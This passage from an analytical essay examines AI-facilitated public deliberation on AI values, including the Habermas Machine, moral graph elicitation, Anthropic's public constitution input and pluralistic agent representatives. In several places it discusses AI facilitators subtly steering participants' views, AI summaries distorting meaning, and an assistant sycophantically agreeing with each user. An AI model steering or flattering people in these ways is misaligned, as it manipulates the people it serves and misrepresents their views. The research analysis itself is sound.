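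Timing also complicates the comparison, because people who used the chatbot moved more before the discussion and less during it (0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for those who watched the video). The discussion might have undone the chatbot's influence, in which case the final ratings would be weak evidence of it. The published averages allow a rough check. Someone who goes up 2 points and then down 1 has moved 3 points but ended 1 point from where she started, and the difference of 2 is twice what she undid. In the AI condition, the two stages add up to 0.97 points, but ratings changed by only 0.73 from start to finish. The discussion therefore undid about 0.12 of the earlier 0.42 points, half the difference.

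About 70% of the early movement therefore remained, about the same proportion as in the video groups. Equal totals could mean that the chatbot gave people arguments they would otherwise have heard from one another. In that case, it would have caused some of the change that other participants would otherwise have caused, without increasing the total. Ratings collected straight after an AI interview, with no discussion to follow, would include all of the early movement. Li and colleagues caution that even an AI carefully designed to be neutral could subtly steer opinion, and they call for audits.

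### How the instructions favour balance

Li and colleagues published the chatbot's full instructions, which forbid open persuasion. The chatbot must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise the participant's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. It must not present one objection after another or invent counterarguments merely to challenge people. Most participants said afterwards that the chatbot was neutral.

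The instructions still direct more effort toward questioning a participant's view than defending it. The chatbot should ask for the main reason behind the view and, once that reason is clear, stop asking for more on the same side. It then asks what the person might be assuming and how an opponent might reason, and it may introduce one competing consideration itself. Because it knows the participant's first rating, it can choose a consideration that opposes that rating. If supporters hear a point against the policy and opponents hear one in favour, any effects will tend to cancel out in the average.

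This treatment is even-handed on whether the police should use facial recognition, because both sides get it, but it favours the habit of giving weight to both sides. Only the comparison with the video can show the effect of this emphasis, because people who reflected in writing and people who used the chatbot both answered questions that had it.

In the sample conversations, the chatbot also supplied content as well as questions. It told the opponent of facial recognition that supporters might see quick identification of suspects as a necessary trade-off for public safety, then asked how such a person would think about privacy. In their heading for this example, Li and colleagues describe this as "steering" a participant's concerns into "balanced justifications". The participant's rating stayed the same, but the reasons given to the group changed, which a measure of opinion shift would not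 detect.

The conversation about Medicaid came closest to a value judgement. A participant held that people who want help from the government should contribute to society, and later remarked that health leads to wealth. The chatbot asked how the principle fitted with the possibility that people may need to be healthy to work. The participant found the question circular, told the group that the rule might be unfair to people with health problems, and lowered their rating from 5 to 4 after the discussion. The chatbot's question was open-ended and drew on the participant's own remark, but it contained one of the main arguments against the policy. To judge whether it was impartial, a researcher would need to check whether the chatbot asked opponents of the requirement equally pointed questions about fairness to people who do contribute.

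On a question about values, the same instructions might favour one answer. Suppose a participant says that honesty always comes before kindness. Following the instructions, the chatbot could ask once for her main reason, invite her to imagine how someone might disagree, and perhaps mention a patient who hears bad news alone. A participant who had answered "it depends" would also get a competing consideration, but she could fit it into her view more easily because she already accepts exceptions. If the first participant then changed her answer to "it depends", she might have discovered an exception she really believes in, or she might have learned what sort of answer was expected.

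## Summaries and statements written for participants

After participants answer a facilitator's questions, somebody usually writes up what they said. The writer determines what the record contains by selecting some remarks, merging the ones that seem alike and giving the result a name, such as "honesty" or "respect". If participants then see the summary, it can change their views too, because they go on to discuss, vote on or quietly accept the writer's words instead of their own. *Toward building deliberative digital media* warns that simply showing people a consensus statement written by AI may amount to "leading the witness".

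Organisers often check a summary by asking participants whether they approve of it, but participants can approve of a summary because it is well written, vague or better than anything they said. A faithful summary keeps the claims participants made, the conditions they attached and the disagreements between them. Most experiments on approval have measured policy opinions, though moral graph elicitation and Anthropic's public constitution project collected value judgements.

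### Three summaries of one conversation

Suppose the quiet member of the invented meeting has just told the others that she was alone when the hospital called with her diagnosis, and that she could not take it in. The man who gave a 9 replies that she would have been furious if the doctor had lied. "Yes," she says, "I didn't want a lie. I wanted them to ask if somebody was with me." A woman who gave a 6 adds that her father never asked about his illness because he didn't want to know, and that the choice was his.

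The facilitator has room for one line on the flip chart, and she could defend any of these:

| Summary | Value it puts first | What the assistant does when a user, alone at midnight, asks what a grim hospital letter means |
|---|---|---|
| "People should hear the truth when they can take it in" | Honesty, with kindness deciding the timing | Asks whether now is a good time, then explains everything, tonight or tomorrow |
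| "People should decide how much they hear" | Autonomy | Asks how much she wants to know, and stops there |
| "Nobody should hear bad news alone" | Care | Encourages her to ring a friend or a nurse before it explains anything |

Each line is based on something someone said, but each leaves something out. The line about timing leaves out the father, who never wanted to hear. The line about deciding for oneself presents the quiet member's complaint about being alone as a complaint about choice. The line about company omits the one point she and the man who gave a 9 agreed on, that the doctor should not have lied.

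All three speakers might nod at any of these lines, so their approval would not show which was the most faithful. But a developer who trained an assistant on one of them would get a different assistant depending on which line was chosen. The choice also affects the rest of the meeting. If the facilitator writes "autonomy" on the flip chart, the next speaker will probably talk about autonomy, and anyone who thinks the summary missed the point has to interrupt to say so. A facilitator can make it easier to object by asking what the line leaves out instead of whether everyone is happy with it.

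### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI facilitator whose only job is to write such statements. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five, and measured opinions on policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members of a group never talked to one another. Each dealt with the system in private, as parties do with a mediator who visits them in separate rooms. One question took about 15 minutes:

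1. Each person writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and selects the statements that do best. Participants see several and rank them for themselves.
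5. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement, and the system repeats the drafting and the simulated election with the critiques included.
6. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best revised statement and the best initial one.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, name the Schulze method as one way to count the votes. Under this method, a statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of its rivals. Suppose the candidates were the three lines about the hospital call, and the reward model predicted these rankings for a group of five:

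| Number of people | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Timing | Deciding for oneself | Company |
| 2 | Company | Deciding for oneself | Timing |
| 1 | Deciding for oneself | Timing | Company |

Only one person ranks the line about deciding for oneself first, but it wins because three of the five prefer it to the line about timing and three prefer it to the line about company. If the reward model mispredicted the last person's ranking by swapping her top two choices, the line about timing would win. Participants can correct such a mistake when they do their own ranking, but only if they are shown the statement they would have preferred.

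The researchers trained the reward model on participants' rankings and the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly. The system therefore learned to write what people endorse, which may differ from what they said. The two probably overlap a good deal, since few people would endorse a gross distortion of their own view.

Critiques gave participants some control over the result. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it merely because they had put work into it, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system used the critiques for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements above the ones written without their critiques.

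### Human mediators and outside judges

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly picking one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's statements averaged about 126 words and the humans' 105.

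The mediators were briefly trained members of the public, and neither they nor the system received a critique in this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the system writes somewhat more popular first drafts than such mediators do. It provides no evidence about professional facilitators, who can also ask people what they meant.

Another 155 raters, who had not taken part in the groups, also judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority view and less like the writer's own opinion. But although participants preferred the machine's statements, the raters saw no statistical difference in whether the statements included the minority view or were a fair summary of the opinions, which was the question closest to faithfulness. The article's opening summary still lists higher "perceived fairness" among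 the raters' findings, perhaps because the machine's statements seemed less like one person's opinion.

Participants' own reports also show that approving of a statement is different from finding it faithful to what they originally said. After two-thirds of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current perspective better than their original opinion did. After 60% of rounds, they said that their view had not changed. If both figures cover the same answers, then in at least a quarter of them participants preferred the group's words while reporting no change in their view. Some may have found the statement better written, but it could also have contained reasons or qualifications that they had never expressed.

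### Agreement after mediation

Groups became less divided after using the machine. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a unanimous one scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

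The score depends on how many people are on each side, regardless of how far apart their ratings are. In the invented meeting, if 5 is neutral, the eight people start four against four, which scores 0. After the facilitator says "so we agree", they are still four against four, although the standard deviation has fallen from 2.9 to 1.7. If she stays silent instead, five people end up favouring honesty and two opposing it, so the score is 37.5 points, even though the ratings are as spread out as at the start. A higher score means more of the group ended up on the same side, which can happen without the ratings converging.

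In a comparison experiment, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement score did not change, and it differed significantly from the mediated groups' score change. Reading other people's opinions alone therefore does not explain the mediated groups' result. The article describes this condition as a direct exchange of views, but participants could not reply to one another, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary conversation would have left the groups equally divided. In the experiment on AI-guided reflection, ten minutes of unaided discussion brought ratings closer together even among people who had prepared by watching an irrelevant video.

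The effect may not depend on AI either. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement. A shared statement that people like may be enough to shift their views. Consistent with this, the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later ratings followed the other members' initial ones. But this is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to the group's view would probably both endorse its statement and change their ratings.

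### Movement toward the majority

About 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of these rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so opinions moved toward the majority more often than away from it. Careless answering is unlikely to explain this, because a majority contains more people who could switch sides by accident, and random errors would therefore tend to shrink it.

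The researchers checked whether the machine had neglected minorities. They used a separate language model to turn each opinion and each group statement into a position on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the weight *w* that best fits

statement = *w* × minority position + (1 − *w*) × majority position

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. On a scale from −1 (the minority's position) to +1 (the majority's position), this change would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

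Minority critiques changed the text, but people still tended to move toward the majority view. This may be because dissenters find the majority's conclusion easier to accept when they see their objections in the group's statement. If so, representing minority views faithfully could lead people to abandon them sooner. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The weight also reveals little about a statement's reasons. A text's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with its author's rating, which accounts for about 41% of the variation in ratings, but even a perfect measure would show only how far a statement leans. A statement about painful truths could fall at exactly the right point between the two sides and still not mention that people who hear bad news alone may take none of it in.

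The researchers also checked whether the machine was biased. They ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who resembled the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. On five questions, opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, agreement that the country should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for encouraging national pride, which is closer to a value judgement, rose from 42% to 57%. If the machine's statements had leaned one way, they might have caused these shifts.

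Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the lean of the statements a group saw and the direction its members moved, and concluded that bias was not responsible. But the estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25. Errors in placing texts on the scale would also tend to hide a real effect. The check makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a modest one.

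### Later work on group statements

Tessler and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed more to strong endorsement than any other part of the system. They also discuss how changing the counting method would change whose views prevail. Work on an earlier version of the system compared a rule that weighs everyone equally with one that considers only the person who likes the statement least. A rule based on strength of feeling would reward people for exaggerating, which is one reason to use rankings. The system's designers choose among these rules before any participant arrives, and that choice is a value judgement about fairness.

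Larger groups would be a harder test, because one dissenter in a group of five supplies about a fifth of the text, while ten dissenters among a thousand supply about 1%. The 2024 article suggests that newer models could handle hundreds of people at once, though the groups in the experiments had no more than five. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that language models' training data and summaries often under-represent minority views. They also warn that satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation, because people may prefer validation to challenge and simplicity to nuance.

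Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to relying on participants to approve summaries. A statement may win approval because it is vague enough to hide a disagreement, and volunteers in a low-stakes experiment are unusually willing to compromise. They cite an attempt to summarise public comments to a US government agency, in which language models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They also argue that people can see why they lost a vote but can't inspect how a model produced a statement they dislike. The Habermas Machine only partly meets this objection, because its rule for counting votes is explicit but a model predicts the votes.

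Tessler and colleagues defend the method by saying that a group statement need not express a single view. Participants may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly or because they trust the process that produced it. That is a reasonable use of a group statement, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret. A high rating could mean "I agree", "this is a fair account of our disagreement" or "I can live with this", and only the second is a judgement of faithfulness.

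### Values cards and the moral graph

Some organisers want to record the values behind people's opinions rather than a common position. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced a method for this, called moral graph elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They tried it with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including a request for advice about abortion.

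A chatbot first interviews each person about how an AI should respond and what they would pay attention to when deciding this. It then writes a "values card" with a short title and a list of things to pay attention to. Software merges cards that seem to describe the same value. Finally, participants read stories about someone who used to act on one value and now acts on another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. Each judgement that the person has become wiser adds an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows form the moral graph, and a value ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, directly or through other values.

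The quiet member's card might be called "Being there", with an instruction for the assistant to notice whether the person is alone and able to take in what it says. The man who gave a 9 might have a card called "Plain speaking". A story could describe a nurse who used to give every patient the facts immediately but learned to wait until a relative arrived. Participants who thought she had become wiser would add an arrow from "Plain speaking" to "Being there".

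The story gives participants a reason to prefer one value, so it can influence the judgement it is meant to elicit. Someone could just as easily write the opposite story, about a nurse who stopped waiting for relatives after a patient died without having had time to say goodbye. If participants found both nurses wiser after the change, the arrows would reflect the stories more than a settled ranking of the values. Organisers can test for this by showing each story to different people.

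Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. They also report, encouragingly, that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. But neither figure measures how much of a participant's interview her card preserved.

Lazar and Manuali, who discuss the method under its earlier name, Democratic Fine-Tuning, call turning whole conversations into a few values "very lossy compression". *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) prints an exchange that shows what can get lost. A participant said that someone considering an abortion needed help from people with no agenda, and full information about the medical support available, so that the choice would be her own. The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value supporting others in decisions that reflect their own values and needs,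 without imposing an agenda, and asked for a time when the participant had felt this way.

The chatbot's version keeps the objection to outside agendas but omits the information and medical support. It also turns a description of what a pregnant woman needs into a description of what the participant values. A participant who accepts this wording and tells a story to match it supplies evidence for it. She might sincerely approve of the finished card, because it describes something she believes.

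Some loss of detail is unavoidable because nobody can compare 500 full conversations at once. But a list of things to attend to retains more than a single word such as "autonomy". Moats and Ganguly question whether public participation should produce abstract principles at all, and point to a University of Washington team that used a collection of cases instead. Recording the hospital call as a case would preserve its details, but anyone applying it to a new situation would still have to decide which details mattered.

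### From public statements to a constitution

Anthropic's public input exercise involved several rounds of selection between the participants' statements and the final constitution. The organisers first removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or badly worded, along with duplicates and requests that were not technically feasible. Much of this screening is routine, but deciding whether two statements are duplicates requires a judgement about what they mean. "Don't lie to people" and "don't hide things from people" may look alike, yet an assistant that fails to mention bad news in a hospital letter breaks only the second rule.

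The Polis platform then grouped the voters by how they had voted, and found two groups. The organisers favoured statements with high "group-aware consensus", which is the two groups' levels of agreement multiplied together, apart from a small correction for statements with few votes. Without that correction, a statement supported by 80% of each group scores 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and a statement supported by 100% of one group and 60% of the other scores 1.0 × 0.6, or 0.60. If the groups are the same size, both statements have 80% support overall, but the one that divides the groups less scores higher.

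Requiring agreement between the groups protects a smaller group from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions on which the groups disagree. For example, a statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities was left out because the groups did not agree on it. A reader of the finished constitution would see neither that proposal nor the dispute about it. The document can accurately list what both groups accepted and still mislead readers about what the public thinks.

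The organisers also combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two AI replies. Participants had voted on the original statements, so their votes are not direct evidence that they approved of the reworded principles. If 90% of people support "the AI should be honest" and 90% support "the AI should be kind", as few as 80% may support both. The votes also do not show how many would accept a combined principle that asks for honesty "where this is kind".

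### Agents that speak for participants

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. The 746 participants, recruited to resemble the US population, divided a budget among four priorities for AI policy. On biological research, for example, the priorities were accountability, freedom, innovation and restrictions. These are policy opinions, though dividing money between freedom and restrictions also calls for a value judgement. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time:

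- In direct discussion, the participant joined a text chat with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- In the pluralistic agents process, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in a chat with other agents.
- In the single AI process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using mock interviews with four invented people.

No other human took part in any of the discussions, so "direct" means only that participants spoke for themselves. In all three processes, an AI "Policy Writer" drafted the final budget.

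On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues say that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire. The agents closed less of the gap on the other two measures, at 53% for the averages on the 10-point scale, or (6.9 − 6.1)/(7.6 − 6.1), and about 40% for the ratings that participants gave during the processes. Participants were most satisfied with direct discussion on all three measures.

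All three processes changed participants' own budgets. The average change was 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the process with pluralistic agents, a statistically significant difference. There was no control group, so careless answering may account for part of both figures, but it should affect them about equally, so it matters less for the 1.5-point difference. Lazar and Manuali argue that delegating to AI representatives takes away people's chance to change their minds by engaging with others. The small difference suggests that most of the change did not require participants to speak for themselves, but the other speakers were AI agents in both cases.

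Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, but these judgements explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between being represented and taking part directly. People could evidently think an agent accurate and still prefer to speak for themselves, so a satisfaction score is a poor substitute for asking about accuracy. An agent could also represent someone accurately in the discussion without influencing the result. One participant complained that the agent had been "steamrolled".

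The Policy Writer's instructions also affected the final budget. When it revised a draft, it had to make "real changes", usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more unless the group clearly favoured the existing version. A reader comparing successive drafts might think a good argument had caused a change that the instructions required.

Simulations with language model agents in place of human participants show that the final budget can depend on how and when an agent speaks. In one set of 6,000 deliberations, a simulated person's preferred budget overlapped 75.0% with the final budget of their own group and 68.8% with those of groups they had not joined, so having a representative increased the overlap by about 6.2 percentage points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. At that rate, an agent told to write 100 words instead of 5 would gain about 3.4 points, more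 than half the increase from having a representative. Agents also gained influence when they spoke later or were told to be less cooperative.

Anthis and colleagues used a similar comparison to test approval of written policies. In 1,000 other simulated deliberations, agents drew up rules for groups of AI systems that work together. The simulated people rated, from 1 to 5, how well a policy represented their perspective. They gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 and a policy from a group that had never heard their views an average of 3.97. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, about four-fifths of the approval did not depend on the group having heard their views. Many of the policies were alike, and 916 of the 1,000 required a human to approve some kinds of action.

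Organisers could run the same check with real people, who may be harder to please than simulated ones. They would show each participant the summary of her own meeting and the summary of another meeting on the same question, without saying which was which. If she rated both equally highly, her approval would be no evidence that the writer had listened to her group. If she clearly preferred her own group's summary, that would show that it included something specific to the meeting, but not necessarily the most important thing. All three lines about the hospital call could pass this check, so somebody would still have to compare them with the transcript.

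## Shifts toward pluralist positions

A summary such as "honesty and kindness both matter" fits at least four outcomes, so it does not by itself show that a discussion has turned people into pluralists. A person can reach any of these outcomes without the others. An active facilitator may make each one more likely, but so may a good discussion with hardly any facilitation, which makes the cause hard to identify.

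### Four outcomes with one name

| Outcome | What a participant might say | A question that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing several values | "Honesty usually wins, but not if he's alone and in shock" | "Can you describe a case where your main value should give way?" |
| Accepting other rankings | "I'd always tell her, but a sensible person could disagree" | "Could a well-informed person reasonably put the other value first?" |
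| Wanting an AI system to accommodate different users | "Let people choose how blunt it is" | "Should the assistant treat everyone the same way?" |
| Choosing the middle of a scale | "5, I suppose" | The rating itself |

Weighing several values and accepting other rankings of them are value judgements. Wanting an accommodating AI system is closer to a policy opinion, because it also depends on beliefs about how people would use the choice it gives them. Someone who gives a rating of 5 may hold any of these views or none.

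A nurse who believes honesty always comes first may still respect colleagues who disagree. Her neighbour, who weighs honesty against kindness case by case, may think anyone with a fixed rule is wrong.

Even "accommodate different users" has several meanings. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe three that AI researchers already use. A system's answers can cover the range of reasonable views, users can steer it toward their own values, or its answers taken together can match how common each view is in the population. They object that an assistant could meet these standards by agreeing with whoever is talking to it. Users would then get different answers, but each would see only their own view. Someone who wants an AI system to respect disagreement may therefore want it to disagree with her sometimes.

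Ratings alone can't separate these outcomes. Suppose ten people rate how often the assistant should tell a distressed user a painful truth. Five give a 1 and five give a 9. After the discussion, those who gave a 1 give a 4, and those who gave a 9 give a 6. The average is still 5, but the standard deviation has fallen from 4.2 to 1.1, so the group has converged.

Nobody in the group has necessarily become a pluralist. The people now at 4 may still think that kindness always comes first, but have changed their factual beliefs after learning that most users find out anyway and suffer more from the delay. The people now at 6 may still think that honesty always comes first, but have grown tired of arguing. The next table shows how many of the ten might hold each view after three invented meetings.

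| | Ratings | Standard deviation | Can name a case where their main value gives way | Think the other side is reasonable | Want users to have a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any meeting | Five 1s, five 9s | 4.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After meeting A | Five 4s, five 6s | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After meeting B | Five 4s, five 6s | 1.1 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| After meeting C | Five 1s, five 9s | 4.2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |

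The ratings alone would show the same result for meetings A and B, although only one of them changed how people weigh values. They would show no effect for meeting C, where most people came to respect the other side.

### Agreement about what is legitimate

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, have a name for some of what the ratings miss. They call it meta-consensus, meaning agreement on which values, beliefs and options deserve a place in the argument, while people go on disagreeing about the answer. It has three forms:

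- Normative meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed values are legitimate. Everyone accepts that honesty and kindness are proper concerns, whichever they put first.
- Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed beliefs are credible and relevant. Everyone accepts that a person in shock might take in very little, even if some doubt it.
- Preference meta-consensus is agreement on the nature of the choice. Everyone might rule out lying, for example, and argue only about timing.

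Normative meta-consensus requires less than accepting other people's rankings of values. A person can agree that kindness is a legitimate concern and still think that anyone who ranks it above honesty is mistaken.

Dryzek and Niemeyer's hardest case is a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado. Some 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights, met monthly and then weekly with a mediator. One activist refused to go on until the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue, but the fundamentalists saw it as entirely moral. The group eventually agreed in writing that communities contain "a range of moral perspectives" and that prevention methods should suit that range. Each side consented to measures it still found objectionable, the activists to moral education in schools and the fundamentalists to sexually explicit material aimed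 at gay men.

In the table's terms, the group wanted a policy that accommodated different people. Neither side started to weigh the other's values alongside its own, and the fundamentalists still opposed legal protection for gay people. After the agreement, an argument about whether being gay is a choice threatened to escalate, and the mediator suggested everyone go home. The case shows that people can agree on a pluralist policy without becoming pluralists themselves, though the evidence comes from accounts of a single dialogue, one of them by the mediator.

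Meta-consensus also depends on who frames the question. Before an Australian deliberative poll on becoming a republic, most participants already ranked the options along a single dimension. Deliberation did not change how many did so, but the dimension changed from elitist versus non-elitist to republican versus monarchist. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect that politicians had planted the earlier framing. A facilitator could also influence the framing by deciding which values go on the flip chart. Dryzek and Niemeyer also warn that agreement can come too early, as it would have if civil rights campaigners had accepted racist values as legitimate to keep a discussion going.

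### Measuring meta-consensus

Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, tried out several measures on the Bloomfield Track jury in Queensland. The twelve jurors ranked the five options for the rainforest road. Before and after the jury, they also sorted 42 statements about the road, some about values and some about facts, on a nine-point scale from "most disagree" to "most agree". Each point had a quota, so jurors had to compare the statements with one another.

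Niemeyer and Dryzek measured preference meta-consensus by checking whether jurors' rankings were single-peaked. The options for the road can be ordered from most to least access: bitumen, gravel, stabilised slopes, no change, closure. A ranking is single-peaked if a juror likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. A juror who ranks closure first and bitumen second breaks this pattern, so she must be judging the road by something other than access. Nine of the twelve rankings fitted the pattern before deliberation and ten fitted it afterwards.

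By chance, about 13% of rankings would fit a given line (16 of the 120 possible), so both figures are high. But the measure is awkward for studying pluralism because it also reaches its maximum when everyone has the same ranking. Five of the twelve jurors ended with identical rankings of all five options. A high score can therefore mean either that people's rankings differ but fit the same line, or that people agree.

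Another measure compares how similarly each of the 66 pairs of jurors sorted the statements with how similarly they ranked the options. If people who share reasons also want the same policy, the two kinds of similarity should correlate, and they correlated more strongly after the jury than before. Niemeyer and Dryzek take this as a sign of better collective reasoning, though with twelve jurors, a few could account for much of the change.

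*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports a pilot in which language model agents agreed more on how to weigh considerations after being assigned diverse personas (d = 0.55), but did not agree more on what to do. This shows why it helps to distinguish the two kinds of agreement, although we cannot infer from the result how people would behave.

The most important finding for pluralism is that the Queensland jurors had normative meta-consensus before they deliberated. None of their positions was hostile to the environment or to the local community, before or after deliberation. Niemeyer and Dryzek cite psychological research by Rokeach, who found that people mostly accept the same basic values in the abstract and differ over priorities and particular cases. The same is probably true of honesty and kindness. If so, a group that concludes "both matter" may be reporting what all its members already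 thought, and researchers without a baseline could credit the facilitator with that agreement.

The jury moved away from compromise. At the start, six jurors' answers significantly matched a position that combined concern about reef damage and community access with hope that upgrading the road would help with both. By the end, no juror's did, and closing the road, an extreme option, had become the most popular first choice. The jurors still valued the community but had come to doubt that it needed this road, partly because there was another route inland.

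For a question about AI behaviour, a researcher could measure recognition of values more directly by asking everyone which value they put first and which others they consider legitimate. Among pairs of people with different first values, the researcher could then count those in which each person accepts the other's. If four people put honesty first and four put kindness first, there are 16 pairs to check. If three people on each side accept the other side's value, recognition is mutual in 9 of the 16 pairs (3 × 3). If all four on one side accept the other side's value but nobody on the other side does the same, the count is 0, even though half the group accepts the other value.

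### What facilitators' instructions encourage

Four common moves by active facilitators could plausibly produce these outcomes. The training slides from NIFI contain wording for most of them.

| Move | Example | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting the missing view | "What viewpoints are missing in our discussion?" | Accepting other rankings |
| Treating disagreement as normal | "Why would someone disagree?" | Accepting other rankings, wanting an accommodating AI system |
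| Asking about trade-offs | "Would you give up ______ in order to achieve ______?" | Weighing several values |
| Summing up as "both matter" | An invented closing line | Choosing the middle, or appearing to weigh several values |

Inviting a missing view matters most when nobody in the group holds it. In the experiment on AI-guided reflection, Li and colleagues tried to give every group of three at least one supporter and one opponent of the policy. They failed in 16.8% of the groups on facial recognition and 52.8% of those on public broadcasting. In such a group, an opposing view may come up only if a facilitator asks about it.

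Like the earlier question about balancing honesty and kindness, the trade-off question presupposes that both values deserve weight. NIFI's closing questions also lean slightly toward change, since one is about how participants' thinking has "changed—or expanded". These wordings make some kinds of answer easier to give than others, though they do not favour honesty over kindness.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) contains the clearest instructions to leave disagreements unresolved. It sets out a training course with three-hour sessions for engineers, research ethics committees, policymakers and students. Small groups identify the ethical problems in a fictional AI system, match them to a European list of seven requirements, such as privacy and safety, and choose measures to address them. In one warm-up dilemma, a chatbot user asks for privacy while revealing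 that they are panicking. Participants discuss whether the chatbot should alert someone else, and the facilitator then asks whether it should tell the user that it has done so.

Prégent and Grinbaum want facilitators to be comfortable when a group ends in disagreement, and to focus on the quality of the arguments. Where it helps, facilitators can ask participants to trace an argument to the moral theory behind it. In the discussion of painful truths, the man who gave a 9 might find that he was relying on deontology, which judges acts by duties such as the duty not to deceive. The woman who gave a 2 might find that she was relying on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

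Tracing arguments in this way could lead both of them to accept other rankings, because each learns that the other's answer follows from a serious tradition and isn't just softness or coldness. However, tracing the arguments gives neither of them a reason to weigh the other's value, and a committed deontologist may leave more committed and with a theory to cite. The group may also stop asking whether he is right, because "You're a deontologist" sounds like an explanation of why he thinks as he does.

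Elsewhere, the course materials go further and encourage trainers to remind participants that there is "no single correct solution". This is sensible advice for choosing among dozens of technical safeguards, but on whether honesty always comes before kindness, it would contradict anyone who believes she has the correct answer. Prégent and Grinbaum's course is meant to change how participants think, because it teaches them to reason about trade-offs. A facilitator who used the same line in deliberative elicitation would be teaching participants a view and then recording it as their own.

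Other instructions in the course make it harder for participants to simply balance values. Groups may choose only eight measures, because participants otherwise tend to select dozens. Facilitators also press them to say which problems are most serious. Someone who has just agreed that privacy and safety both matter then has to choose between them for the last place on the list. Active facilitation can therefore force people to rank values as well as encourage them to respect them all.

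Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilots with 432 people. Some groups, but not all, reached consensus after comparing their reasoning. Professional background affected where people started. Lawyers turned quickly to privacy and discrimination, and many engineers to robustness and safety. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure learning outcomes quantitatively, so it is unknown whether any participants became more pluralist.

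### When the conflict is real

Participants may also become more pluralist because they have learned something. A man may give a 9 without having thought about people who hear bad news alone. If the quiet member's story makes him consider them and he then makes an exception, he has responded to a reason. The facilitator who called on her helped, but so would a neighbour who asked the same question. On this explanation, people end up weighing several values because the values really do conflict, which any decent discussion would reveal.

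In *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied discussions in which students did most of this work themselves. They put 51 Korean undergraduates into groups of three to discuss five dilemmas about household robots, such as whether a robot should get an emotional upgrade after the user's mother has grown attached to it. They describe giving the groups instructions, including one to reach a consensus, but mention no facilitator. They scored 83 discussions for integrative complexity, the extent to which a group considers different perspectives and connects them.

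Discussions scored higher when students argued from feelings and experience and when they openly acknowledged ambiguity. They scored lower when students built on one another's ideas more often, perhaps because agreeing and elaborating can keep a group on one side of a question. The result for personal experience fits the quiet member's story well, but the result for ambiguity is less informative because saying "it depends" already partly counts toward the score.

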